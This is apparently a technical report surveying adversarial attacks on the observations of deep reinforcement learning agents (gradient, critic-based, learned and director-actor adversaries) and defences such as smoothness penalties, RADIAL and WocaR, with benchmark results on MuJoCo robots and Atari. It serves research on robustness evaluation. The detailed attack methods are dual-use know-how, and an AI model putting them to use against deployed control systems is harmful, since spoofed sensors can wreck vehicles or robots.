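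In two or more dimensions the boundary is normally a curve or a surface. Suppose the state space is a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.05. One isolated tied state affects 0.1¹⁰ of the volume, or one part in ten billion, while a flat boundary across the cube affects 10 per cent, however many dimensions there are.

What matters is how often the agent visits these states, so their volume may also be the wrong measure. Steering the yacht left and steering it right are equally good when it is exactly on its track, and a good crew keeps it close to the track most of the time. The agent may therefore spend most of its time near a boundary that takes up little of the state space.

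A better argument for Li and colleagues' conclusion doesn't need the intrinsic adversary. Near a boundary, the two actions are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one loses little. Suppose that Q\*(s, a) changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states. An agent that takes the best action for a state within ε of the true one loses at most 2Lε at that step, and at most 2Lε/(1 − β) in total. This original bound covers every adversary with budget ε, and it shows that the ordinary optimal policy is nearly optimal against attack when L is small. The bound isn't useful when L is large. At the harbour mouth, a shift of a few metres can make a safe order wreck the ship, and no policy could fully make up for that.

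The assumption is easier to accept for Atari games, where an attack usually changes the brightness of pixels slightly. The change can mislead the network, but it can't move the ball to another part of the screen. Li and colleagues show pairs of true and attacked screens from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner for which the same action is best. Their method, designed around this theory, earned almost the same rewards with and without attack on four Atari games. This supports the assumption for attacks on pixels, but it is only weak evidence for attacks that falsify a position or speed, where the numbers that the adversary changes are the state itself.

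The assumption is a bigger problem when actions are continuous. In the boat example, the best rudder order is proportional to the offset, so every offset has a different best action. B\*(s) then contains only s, and the ISA-MDP is an ordinary MDP with no adversary. The assumption could instead require only that the best actions be nearly equal, but then the optimal policy would lose some value under attack, and the theorem would need a bound like the one above.

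### Robust training still costs reward

If the two goals share a best policy, training for robustness should not have to reduce performance much when there is no attack. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, using four robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They trained one agent in the usual way and another against the strongest adversary, then attacked both with six methods. The natural reward is the average reward per episode without an attack, and the attack reward is the average under the worst of the six.

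| Robot | Budget ε | Natural reward, usual training | Natural reward, robust training | Attack reward, usual training | Attack reward, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Robust training reduced the natural reward by between 32 and 72 per cent, although it greatly improved performance under attack. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to the training process. They prove that under certain conditions both standard and robust training converge to a stationary policy, which small changes to the network no longer improve but which may not be the best policy overall. They argue that the strongest adversary creates many more of these stationary policies, and that they tend to be robust but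 earn little reward. Their method weakens the adversary during part of the training and recovers some of the lost reward.

This may well be part of the explanation, but a real conflict between the two goals would produce much the same table. The robots have continuous actions, and the ISA-MDP theorem gives no reason to expect the two goals to agree in that case. Separating the two explanations would require a task where the best robust policy is known exactly, so that one could measure how far training falls short of it.

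### Several agents

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, extend the model to a team of agents that share a reward. Each agent has its own adversary, so two agents may see different false versions of the same state. In one example, the agents must spread out to cover several landmarks, but false observations send them the wrong way and one landmark is left uncovered. As with one agent, there may be no joint policy that is best from every state. There may also be no Nash equilibrium (a set of policies from which no agent or adversary gains by deviating alone) that holds from every state. The equilibrium for one state can require behaviour that conflicts with the equilibrium for another, and an agent that can't tell the states apart has to compromise. A related paper by He and several of the same authors proves that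 an equilibrium exists if each adversary must map different true states to different false ones, so that it can't make two states look alike. Han and colleagues instead fix the probabilities of the starting states and maximise the average worst-case value. They prove that some joint policy achieves this maximum if there are finitely many states and actions. A team of one agent is an SA-MDP, so the result also covers the policies that the three-state example needed.

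### Comparison with the H-infinity game

In both the SA-MDP and the H-infinity game, a controller must act on corrupted information, but the two differ in most other respects. The following comparison is original to this report.

| | H-infinity game | SA-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the adversary | Any disturbance, at a price of γ² per unit of energy | Anything in B(s) for free, nothing outside it |
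| What the adversary changes | The plant's motion and the measurements | The observations only |
| Controller's memory | The whole record, or a summary of it | The latest observation only |
| Randomised control | No help for linear plants with quadratic cost | Sometimes necessary |
| Dynamics | Known equations | Usually learned by trial and error |
| Chance | None; every uncertainty is worst-case | Transitions are random, observations are worst-case |

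#### Limit or price

The H-infinity bound scales with the size of the disturbance, whereas an SA-MDP value applies to one particular B(s). That value is still a lower bound on the reward if the adversary does less than B(s) allows, but the bound doesn't improve. If the adversary goes even slightly beyond B(s), the value is no longer a guaranteed bound.

The adversary can show the most harmful state in B(s) at every step, because its perturbations have no total budget.

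Bernhard's cost densities can express a hard limit like B(s). But his calculus takes a maximum over all uncertainties, whereas the SA-MDP averages over the random transitions. A controller that keeps track of the cost-to-come would treat an unlikely transition as if the adversary had chosen it, so it would be too cautious for an SA-MDP.

#### Memory

Unlike the output-feedback controllers, the policies in Theorems 3 to 5 use only the latest observation, which can substantially reduce their reward. In the three-state example, an agent that knows it starts in S1 and can count steps can move on once and then stay in S2 forever, without using any observation. It earns 100, compared with 60.7 for the best memoryless policy.

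This advantage depends on knowing the starting state and on predictable transitions. Without these, the agent needs its observations, and the adversary also benefits from accounting for the agent's memory.

#### Randomisation

A controller that can't tell two states apart has to hedge. If its actions are continuous and the cost is quadratic, it can take an action in between. For the ship with the distance-only receiver, staying put guaranteed a cost of 1, whereas tossing a coin between the two full shifts would give a cost of 0 or 4, an average of 2. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so randomizing between controls doesn't help in linear-quadratic problems.

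The agent in the three-state example has no action between staying and moving on, so it can hedge only by choosing at random. This works because the adversary picks the observation before the agent draws its action. Whether randomisation helps therefore depends more on the available actions and the shape of the cost than on which of the two theories is used. A car that must pass an obstacle on the left or the right may need to randomise even though its steering is continuous, because a middle course would hit the obstacle.

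#### Sensitivity to observations

The two models can also lead to opposite conclusions about how strongly a controller should react to its observations. Theorem 5 favours policies whose actions change little when the observation changes. In the boat example with μ = 1, by contrast, the H-infinity controller reacts more strongly as it becomes more robust. A steady reading of 1 metre off the track leads to a rudder order of 0.5 with the LQG controller, 0.77 with the H-infinity controller at γ = 2, and 1.41 at the limit γ = √2.

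This is because the H-infinity opponent can also push the boat, and the controller can detect the push only through its readings. A controller that ignored them would let the boat drift indefinitely. The SA-MDP adversary can't push anything, so in the theory reacting less doesn't cause such drift. A real boat faces currents as well as spoofers, so an autopilot trained to be insensitive to false positions might also respond too slowly to a real drift.

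#### Known and learned dynamics

An H-infinity designer can check the bound in advance from the plant's matrices. In an SA-MDP, the Bellman equation for Ṽ_π is just as exact if p and R are known and there are few enough states to list.

Neither condition normally holds in deep reinforcement learning, so the designer has to train a policy from experience and estimate Ṽ_π by attacking the policy. The reward the agent earns under an attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case value, since a stronger attack may exist. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how close the attack comes to the optimal adversary.

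## Computing the worst observations for a fixed policy

Testing with a weak attack may make a fragile agent look robust. The attacks proposed since 2017 differ mainly in how much of the future they account for. The simplest target only the agent's next action, while the strongest use a whole planned sequence of false observations.

Several papers have tested their attacks on the same agent, which Zhang and colleagues trained and published in 2020. The agent is a network that controls Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward without falling. Its training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, with no defence against attack. The agent observes 11 numbers, and an adversary with a budget of ε = 0.075 can change each of them, after rescaling, by up to 0.075. Without an adversary, the agent earns a reward of 3,168 per episode. Random noise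 within the budget reduces this only to 2,915.

### Making the preferred action less likely

Huang and colleagues borrowed the fast gradient sign method from research on image classifiers. For a linear function wᵀx, the most effective change that alters no input by more than ε is ε·sign(w), which raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. The output then changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so tiny changes add up when there are many inputs. A neural network is not linear, but the method treats it as linear near the current input x and uses the gradient in place of w:

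η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, θ the network's parameters and y its action probabilities. J is minus the logarithm of the probability of the action the agent currently prefers, so increasing J makes that action less likely. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a value for each action and always takes the one with the highest value, so it has no action probabilities. Because the gradient of J would then be zero almost everywhere, Huang and colleagues converted the values into probabilities to compute the attack.

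The attacked agents played four Atari games. Their input is the last four screens, each reduced to 84 × 84 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, which makes 28,224 numbers. In many cases, ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. This is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so storing the attacked picture in that format erases the change. A real adversary could not make so small a change in an 8-bit video signal and would have to alter the numbers just before they enter the network.

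The adversary can also concentrate the same total change in a few pixels, which at ε = 0.001 is enough to turn about 28 pixels from black to white. Huang and colleagues found this version the most damaging. In Pong, it drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

The method needs the network's parameters, but an adversary without them can compute the perturbation on another agent trained for the same game. The attack was weaker when the two agents had less in common, but in most games, perturbations computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm still reduced the score significantly.

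In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), Kos and Song moved a policy network's input in the direction of an adversarial perturbation and mapped which action the network chose along the way. They found that small steps could change the choice drastically.

Repeating the gradient step makes the attack stronger. Zhang and colleagues took ten steps against undefended DQN agents, changing each pixel by at most one grey level (ε = 1/255). The score fell from 21 to −21 (the lowest possible) in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist.

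This attack ignores which action replaces the preferred one. If the second choice is almost as good, the attack can change the action at every step while barely reducing the agent's return, and the evaluator will overestimate the agent's robustness.

### Changing the action as much as possible

A robot's actions are usually continuous, so there is no short list of alternatives to choose between. A PPO policy for a robot computes an average action μ(s) and adds random noise with covariance Σ. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, picks the false state ŝ in B(s) that maximises

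(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)).

The attack is based on the paper's Theorem 5, which bounds the agent's loss by how much its action distribution can change. The gradient of this change is zero at the true state, where the change is smallest, so the attack adds random noise to its steps to move away from that state. It needs access only to the policy, and it reduced the agent's reward on Hopper to 1,505.

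However, a large change of action need not do much harm. A crew that turns too sharply in open water loses little, but a slightly late turn at the harbour mouth can wreck the ship. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the MAD attack only reduced the agent's reward from its natural level of 4,620 to 4,469. The agent was still far from robust, since an attack that took the consequences of actions into account reduced its reward to 914.

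### Taking the consequences of one false observation into account

A critic is a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Pattanaik and colleagues proposed in 2018 to use a critic to find observations that trigger bad actions. In the form that Zhang and colleagues corrected, the attack starts at the true state s⁰ and repeats

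sᵏ⁺¹ = sᵏ − η · proj[∇ Q(s⁰, π(sᵏ))],

where the gradient is with respect to sᵏ, η is now the step size, and proj keeps the result inside B(s⁰). The first argument of Q stays at s⁰ because the robot really is there. Only its action depends on the false state.

The original version took the gradient of Q(sᵏ, π(sᵏ)), which varies both arguments of Q. Suppose a ship is 10 metres off its track, the crew shifts it back by nine tenths of the reported offset, and Q is minus the square of the offset that remains. If the reported offset is correct, the ship ends 1 metre off.

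If a spoofer can change the reading by up to 5 metres, the original rule moves it towards the value that would be worst if it were true, which is 15 metres. The crew then shifts the ship by 13.5 metres, leaving it 3.5 metres off on the other side. The corrected rule lowers the reading to 5 metres, which leaves the ship 5.5 metres off. Pattanaik and colleagues compared several points by the correct quantity, Q(s⁰, π(ŝ)), but only along the direction of the original gradient.

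PPO causes a similar problem because it learns only V(s), the value of being in a state. Evaluators adapted the attack by showing the agent the state with the lowest V, but the agent's response to that state may be harmless in the true state. This version reduced the agent's reward to 1,799 on Hopper, but only from 4,620 to 4,589 on Walker2d. An evaluator relying on it would have thought the Walker2d agent almost immune.

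Even a correct formula fails if the critic is poor. The critic from training may be inaccurate, or its gradient may point in a useless direction. The robust Sarsa attack avoids this dependence by training a new critic for the finished policy. (Sarsa is an older learning method named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.) The evaluator runs the agent, records its transitions and minimises

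Σ [r + βQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]².

The first sum makes Q satisfy the Bellman equation for the policy. The second penalises critics whose value changes sharply when the action changes slightly, because such jumps are usually network errors and would mislead the attack.

Robust Sarsa reduced Hopper's reward to 779, whereas the same attack without the second sum, the penalty, reduced it only to 2,757. The penalty weakened the attack on the undefended Humanoid agent, where the reward fell to 716 without it and 1,036 with it. Combining robust Sarsa with MAD reduced Hopper's reward to 734.

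### Why the adversary has to plan

The critic estimates future reward assuming that the agent will see true observations from the next step on. An attack that minimises an exact critic at every step never helps the agent, because it is one step of policy improvement starting from an adversary that always shows the true observations. But a single improvement step may not produce the worst adversary.

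Suppose a crew can anchor outside a harbour for a reward of 5 or enter a channel that later forks. The correct branch gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one gives 0. The crew enters with probability 0.8 and then takes the correct branch with probability 0.9, so its expected reward is 9 if it enters and 8.2 for the whole trip. False readings can change the first probability by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 0.6.

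At the fork, every sensible attack lowers the chance of the right branch to 0.3, which makes the channel worth only 3. At the entrance, the gradient attack makes the preferred action, entering, less likely. So does the critic attack, because its critic still assigns the channel a value of 9. Both reduce the value of the trip to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The worst adversary makes the crew enter with certainty, which reduces the value to 3. Maximising only the change in probabilities gives no basis for choosing either direction at the entrance.

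Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, use examples like this to prove that four families of attack can miss the worst case. The attacks make the best action less likely, make the worst action more likely, minimise the critic's value, or maximise the change in the policy.

### The adversary's own decision process

Against a fixed agent, as the previous section explained, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which it chooses the false state ŝ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, write this MDP out and train an adversary on it. The next state follows the probabilities

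p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a),

and the adversary's reward is

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = − [Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)] / [Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)].

The fraction is the agent's average reward over the actions that could have led from s to s′, weighted by their probability. The adversary needs this average because it chooses the agent's observation but not its action. A large penalty for any ŝ outside B(s) keeps the adversary to the allowed observations.

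When there are too many states to list, a neural network can learn the adversary's policy by trial and error:

1. The adversary's network receives the true state s and proposes a change Δ.
2. The program clips s + Δ to the nearest point in B(s) and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent acts, and the environment returns a reward r and the next state s′.
4. The program records (s, Δ, −r, s′), and after each batch of records PPO updates the adversary.

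This attack needs no gradients from the agent, so it still works when they are misleading or unavailable. It does need the true state, the rewards and many practice runs. An evaluator with a simulator has all of these, but an outside attacker often would not.

A grid-world example shows that the weakness need not come from a neural network. The agent's policy is exactly optimal when there is no adversary, and the adversary may only replace the agent's observed position with one of the four neighbouring squares. The learned adversary makes the agent enter a trap repeatedly, so its undiscounted total reward falls without limit.

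The learned adversary reduced Hopper's reward to 636. Its advantage over Robust Sarsa was larger on two other robots. Ant, a four-legged robot, received a reward of 268 under Robust Sarsa and −872 under the learned adversary, while HalfCheetah received 489 and −660. Both robots mostly stopped under Robust Sarsa but moved backwards under the learned adversary.

Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe the trained network. The MDP has an optimal solution, but PPO may not find it.

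### A director and an actor

The learned adversary must choose a whole observation at each step, which for an Atari agent means 28,224 numbers. Sun and colleagues trained such an adversary against several Atari agents, and it did little better than random noise.

Their alternative uses the fact that a false observation matters only through the action probabilities it produces. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so an adversary that decides how the probabilities should change has a much smaller problem to learn. Sun and colleagues divide the work between two parts:

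- The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, sees the true state and chooses a direction in which to push the agent's action probabilities.
- The actor, which does not learn, uses the agent's gradients to find the observation in B(s) that pushes the probabilities as far as possible in that direction.

If the agent always takes its top-rated action, the director picks an action and the actor searches for an observation that makes the agent take it. For a robot with continuous actions, the director picks a target action and the actor searches for an observation that brings the robot's action as close to the target as the budget allows.

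The adversary loses nothing by pushing the agent's action probabilities as far as possible in its chosen direction. If the rest of the adversary's strategy stays the same, the agent's expected total reward is linear in its action probabilities in the current state, so if a small push lowers the total, a larger push in the same direction lowers it further. Sun and colleagues prove that some worst adversary always pushes to the limit, and that the best director together with an exact actor is a worst adversary.

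In practice both parts are approximate. The actor takes a single gradient step, and when the agent's policy is random, the actor maximises a weighted sum of the size of the push and its alignment with the chosen direction. The weight hardly mattered in Pong, where the agent scored between −20 and −18 for weights from 0.2 to 5.

The table gives the average score of undefended DQN agents over 1,000 episodes. Both learned adversaries trained for the same number of steps.

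| Game | ε | No attack | One gradient step | Learned adversary | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

The learned adversary has the better theoretical justification, but it was weaker than a single gradient step in all of these games. Planning made a big difference in RoadRunner but little in Freeway. In Seaquest, a gradient attack with momentum reached 2,337, almost the same score as the director and actor.

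All these budgets are smaller than one grey level. In Pong, an attack by Zhang and colleagues with ten gradient steps already forced the lowest possible score at one grey level, so planning seems to matter in that game only for changes too small for an 8-bit image to store.

### One undefended agent under eight conditions

Sun and colleagues also attacked the Hopper agent that Zhang and colleagues published. The table shows the results at ε = 0.075, each averaged over 50 episodes. The last column comes from the two 2021 papers.

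| Attack | What the evaluator needs | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,168 | 3,167 |
| Random noise | Nothing about the agent | 2,915 | 2,101 |
| Lowest V | Policy and value network | 1,799 | 1,464 |
| Maximal action difference | Policy | 1,505 | 1,410 |
| Robust Sarsa | Policy and recorded runs | 779 | 794 |
| Robust Sarsa with MAD | Policy and recorded runs | 734 | – |
| Learned adversary | Runs of the agent, true states and rewards | – | 636 |
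| Director and actor | The same, and the policy | – | 160 |

The two figures for random noise differ by 814, more than five times the standard error. The papers probably generated the noise differently, and even this simple baseline is hard to compare across papers.

The director and actor also did better than the learned adversary on Ant (−2,580 against −872) and Walker2d (804 against 1,086). They did worse on HalfCheetah (−356 against −660), so the paper's claim that its attack is universally stronger is overstated.

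An evaluator should run several attacks, each with several settings, and keep the lowest result. Sun and colleagues trained 50 director-and-actor adversaries for each robot and reported the strongest, and chose the best of 30 critics for robust Sarsa.

An adversary may be able to force the reward below 160. In 2025 experiments by Li, Lv and colleagues, the ordinarily trained Hopper agent's reward fell to 79 at the same budget. That was a different agent, so we can't tell from these two numbers which set of attacks is stronger.

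### Attacks at chosen moments

The adversaries above can falsify every observation, but a real one might manage only a few. In a review of earlier attacks, Zhang and colleagues describe a 2017 adversary by Lin and colleagues that attacks at only some time steps and can lure the agent towards a chosen state. Kos and Song used the agent's value function to guide their attacks.

In the harbour example, a single false reading at the entrance reduces the value of the trip from 8.2 to 7.4 at worst. If the spoofer uses it at the fork instead, the value falls to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4, close to the value of 3 that results from two false readings.

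If the adversary can attack only a limited number of times, the state of its MDP can include the number of attacks left. At each step, the adversary then chooses between showing the true observation and using up one attack, and the same training methods apply. Making the attack undetectable requires a constraint on the whole sequence of observations, since a limit on the number of attacks does not ensure this.

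### Removing features instead of changing them

A budget ε lets the adversary change every sensor a little. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) doubt in *ADMISSABLE* that this is the most likely threat to a robot, because an attacker may find it easier to destroy one sensor than to adjust all of them slightly.

In one model of adversarial missingness, the adversary hides a set u of at most k features from the agent. The set stays the same in every state and at every step, as if a sensor had broken permanently. The adversary chooses the set that minimizes the expected total reward from the starting state.

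The agent knows which features are missing because its input contains a zero for each one and a separate indicator that marks it as absent. Similarly, a crew with a blank GPS display knows to rely on the compass, which it would not know if the display showed a false position. Once the agent knows which features are missing, it faces an ordinary POMDP, because the rule that produces its observations is fixed.

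The worst case is also much easier to compute. Stahlhofen and colleagues tested only k = 1, so they could run the agent with each feature removed in turn and take the lowest average. This takes 11 sets of runs for Hopper, 17 for Walker and 105 for their version of Ant, and the only error is sampling noise. The method soon becomes impractical as k grows, because Ant has 187,460 possible sets of three missing features.

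They compared two ways of training with a missing feature. One agent lost a feature chosen uniformly at random in each episode. The other more often lost the features whose absence did the most damage, an approach related to alternating training, in which an agent and a learned adversary train in turn. The second agent did better on all three robots when the worst feature was missing. Its advantage was largest on Ant, where the first agent failed badly even though each feature had been missing at some point in its training. An average over features can easily hide such a failure. If one missing feature out of 105 reduces the reward to zero and the others do no harm, the average falls by less than 1 per cent.

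Every agent in this comparison was trained with missing features, so the results do not show how an ordinary agent would perform when features are missing. An ordinary agent has no input indicating that a feature is missing, so it would treat the zero as a real reading, which could differ from the true value by much more than ε.

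## Making a policy insensitive to perturbed observations, and certifying it

Every attack in the previous section works by changing what the agent does. If no false observation in B(s) changes the agent's action probabilities much, the adversary can do little harm, and Theorem 5 turns this into a bound on the loss. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues used that bound to design a defence that adds a penalty to the training objective for the largest change in action probabilities that a false observation in B(s) could cause.

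Theorem 5 uses the largest change over all states, but training only samples the states that the agent visits, so Zhang and colleagues add up the changes over those. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) justify this in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Let D(s) be the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ) for ŝ in B(s). They prove that the corrected bound of Theorem 5, 2R_max D/(1 − β)², still holds for the expected loss if D is the average of D(s) instead of the maximum. The average is over the states that the agent visits in unattacked runs, with less weight on later ones. Unattacked runs are enough because an attacked run passes through the same states until the first action that differs.

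### The penalty for PPO, DDPG and DQN

For PPO, whose actions are normally distributed around μ(s) with covariance Σ, Zhang and colleagues replace the total variation distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It has a simple formula for normal distributions, and D_TV is never more than √(½ D_KL). The penalty is

R_PPO = ½ · sum over s of max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

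The MAD attack maximises the same expression, so the agent in effect trains against that attack, but it never acts on the false observations, so the method needs no extra experience. Zhang and colleagues tried six weights for the penalty, from 0.003 to 1, and raised the budget ε gradually from zero over the first three quarters of training.

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns a single action π(s) for each state. The total variation distance between two different fixed actions is always 1, however close they are, so it can't guide training. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagine normal noise of standard deviation σ added to both actions. For small differences the distance is then proportional to the gap between the actions, which gives

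R_DDPG = √(2/π) · (1/σ) · sum over s of max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖.

(The constant is twice what the definition of D_TV used so far implies, but the weight on the penalty absorbs the difference.)

For a DQN agent, the distance is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it changes. Here the penalty acts on the Q-values. If a\* is the preferred action at the true state and c a small positive number,

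R_DQN = sum over s of max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }.

If some false observation puts another action 0.3 ahead of a\*, the penalty is 0.3. Once a\* leads every other action by at least c throughout B(s), the penalty stops changing and training can focus on reward.

### Finding the worst false observation

Each penalty contains a maximisation over ŝ, which training has to repeat for every state in every batch. For PPO, gradient ascent can't start from the true state because the gradient there is zero, as in the MAD attack. For a policy μ(s) = ks with one input and unit variance, the quantity to maximise is k²(ŝ − s)², and its slope at ŝ = s is 0 however large k is. The DQN penalty doesn't have this problem, because the gap between two Q-values normally has a nonzero slope at the true state.

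One solution is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each step:

ŝ ← proj[ ŝ + η ∇R(ŝ) + √(2η/b) · ξ ]

Here R(ŝ) is the expression to maximise, ξ is standard normal noise, b sets its strength and proj keeps the result inside B(s). The first step is pure noise, which moves ŝ to a point where R has a nonzero gradient. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps, each of length ε/10. Training didn't take ten times longer, because most of the time goes into simulating the robot. But the search may miss the worst ŝ, and the agent then learns to resist only the perturbations that the search found.

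The other solver, convex relaxation, overestimates the maximum instead. It computes bounds on each layer of the network in turn. Suppose a network reads the ship's offset x and slows the ship by |x|, which it computes with two neurons as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The true offset is 0, and a spoofer can shift the reading by up to 1. The crudest method, interval bound propagation, bounds each neuron's output between 0 and 1, and therefore bounds the sum between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1. The interval bound is too high because it adds the two neurons' maximums, which occur at different readings, x = 1 and x = −1.

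A linear relaxation replaces each neuron with a straight line that lies above it over the whole interval:

max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

In the sum, x cancels and the bound is exactly 1. In larger networks, the bounds are still somewhat loose. Interval propagation takes about twice as much computation as running the network, and the mixture of interval and linear bounds that Zhang and colleagues used takes a few times as much.

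Minimising an upper bound also limits the true maximum, but a loose bound penalises the network for changes that no adversary could cause.

### The results of 2020

Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train agents to control three simulated robots, and attacked each agent in five ways: random noise, the lowest-V attack, MAD, robust Sarsa, and robust Sarsa combined with MAD. The attack reward in the table is the lowest of the five average rewards, each over 50 episodes.

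| Robot | ε | Undefended: natural / attack | Penalty with SGLD: natural / attack | Penalty with relaxation: natural / attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

The penalty barely reduced natural reward, and on Humanoid it increased it. Humanoid has 376 observation variables and is hard to train, so a smoother policy may be easier to learn there. Because results vary widely between training runs, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents of each kind per robot, and most of the penalised agents did better under attack than the ordinary ones.

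They also tried training the agent on attacked observations, but with half of the training steps under attack, the Hopper agent's natural reward fell to 174. This is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, because the lowest-V attack they used is poor at finding harmful observations.

How robust a policy appears depends heavily on the attack. Under a Sarsa attack without the smoothness penalty, the SGLD agent on Hopper received a reward of 3,643, more than it received with no attack. Robust Sarsa, which includes the penalty, reduced the same agent's reward to 1,403.

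The results for the other two algorithms were similar. On Ant with ε = 0.2, the penalty raised the attack reward of the median of 11 DDPG agents from 142 to 2,007 and its natural reward from 1,487 to 2,186. On Atari games with a budget of one grey level, DQN agents trained with the relaxation lost almost no reward under a ten-step gradient attack. Their natural reward was somewhat lower than without the relaxation, at 30 instead of 34 in Freeway and 1,235 instead of 1,308 in BankHeist.

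### Counting what a wrong action costs

The penalty treats all changes of action alike, whether the ship is in open water or at the harbour mouth. An exact formula, the performance difference lemma, shows what this leaves out. Let the advantage A(s, a) be the amount by which action a beats the agent's average in state s. The loss from an attack equals

−1/(1 − β) × the average of A(s, a),

over the states that the attacked agent visits and the actions it takes there. If every advantage lies between −m and m, and D is the largest D(s), the loss is therefore at most 2Dm/(1 − β). With β = 0.99 and D = 0.01 this is 2m. If a single mistake costs no more than the largest reward R_max, the bound is 2R_max, whereas the sharpest bound that uses only D, β and R_max is about 100R_max. So a small D gives a useful guarantee when the agent can recover from its mistakes.

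RADIAL (Oikarinen et al., 2021) uses convex relaxation to bound the probability of each action over B(s). It then trains on the usual PPO objective, evaluated for a pessimistic policy that gives each action with positive advantage its lower-bound probability and each action with negative advantage its upper-bound probability.

Suppose an agent takes a good action, with advantage 2, with probability 0.6 and a bad one, with advantage −3, with probability 0.4. The average advantage is 0. If false observations can reduce the probability of the good action to 0.4, the pessimistic average is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1, and the RADIAL loss is 1. If the advantages were a hundred times smaller, the loss would be 0.01, but D(s) would still be 0.2.

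RADIAL averages over states from undisturbed runs, whereas the exact formula requires states from attacked runs. Andam and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most a constant times the average of D(s). The penalty of Zhang and colleagues reduces this average, which is a good reason to use the penalty with RADIAL.

RADIAL shares a weakness with the one-step critic attacks, because its advantage assumes that the agent sees true observations from the next step on. WocaR, published by Liang and colleagues in 2022, estimates the worst-case value instead. Let A_adv(s) be the set of actions that some observation in B(s) would make the agent take. Then

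Q_wc(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + β · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′) ].

WocaR trains a second network to estimate Q_wc, the value of an action when an attacker perturbs later observations as harmfully as possible, and then trains the policy to favour actions with a high Q_wc. The second network is trained to satisfy a Bellman equation that assumes the next action is the worst one in A_adv, the set of actions that perturbed observations could make the policy choose. Bounds on the policy network's output show which actions could belong to A_adv, so training doesn't require running an attacker.

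In the harbour example of the previous section, anchoring outside was worth 5, and the channel led to a fork where the right branch was worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Suppose the crew always takes the right branch on a true reading, but one allowed false reading sends it down the wrong one. Both branches are then in A_adv, so Q_wc is 0 for entering and 5 for anchoring (ignoring the discount), and WocaR trains the crew to anchor. RADIAL would still encourage it to enter. If training makes the decision at the fork insensitive to false readings, the wrong branch is no longer in A_adv, and Q_wc for entering rises to 10.

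The second network learns from undisturbed runs, so its estimates may be poorest in states that the agent reaches only under attack. According to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), WocaR also uses Zhang and colleagues' penalty and weights it more heavily in states where a bad action is catastrophic.

### A test against 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues trained new agents with each of these methods and attacked every agent they reported with 2,328 attackers. These were 432 robust Sarsa critics, 600 learned adversaries and 1,296 director-and-actor pairs, each with different settings. The table gives natural reward and the lowest reward across the three kinds of attack. "SA" is the penalty of Zhang and colleagues.

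| Method | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
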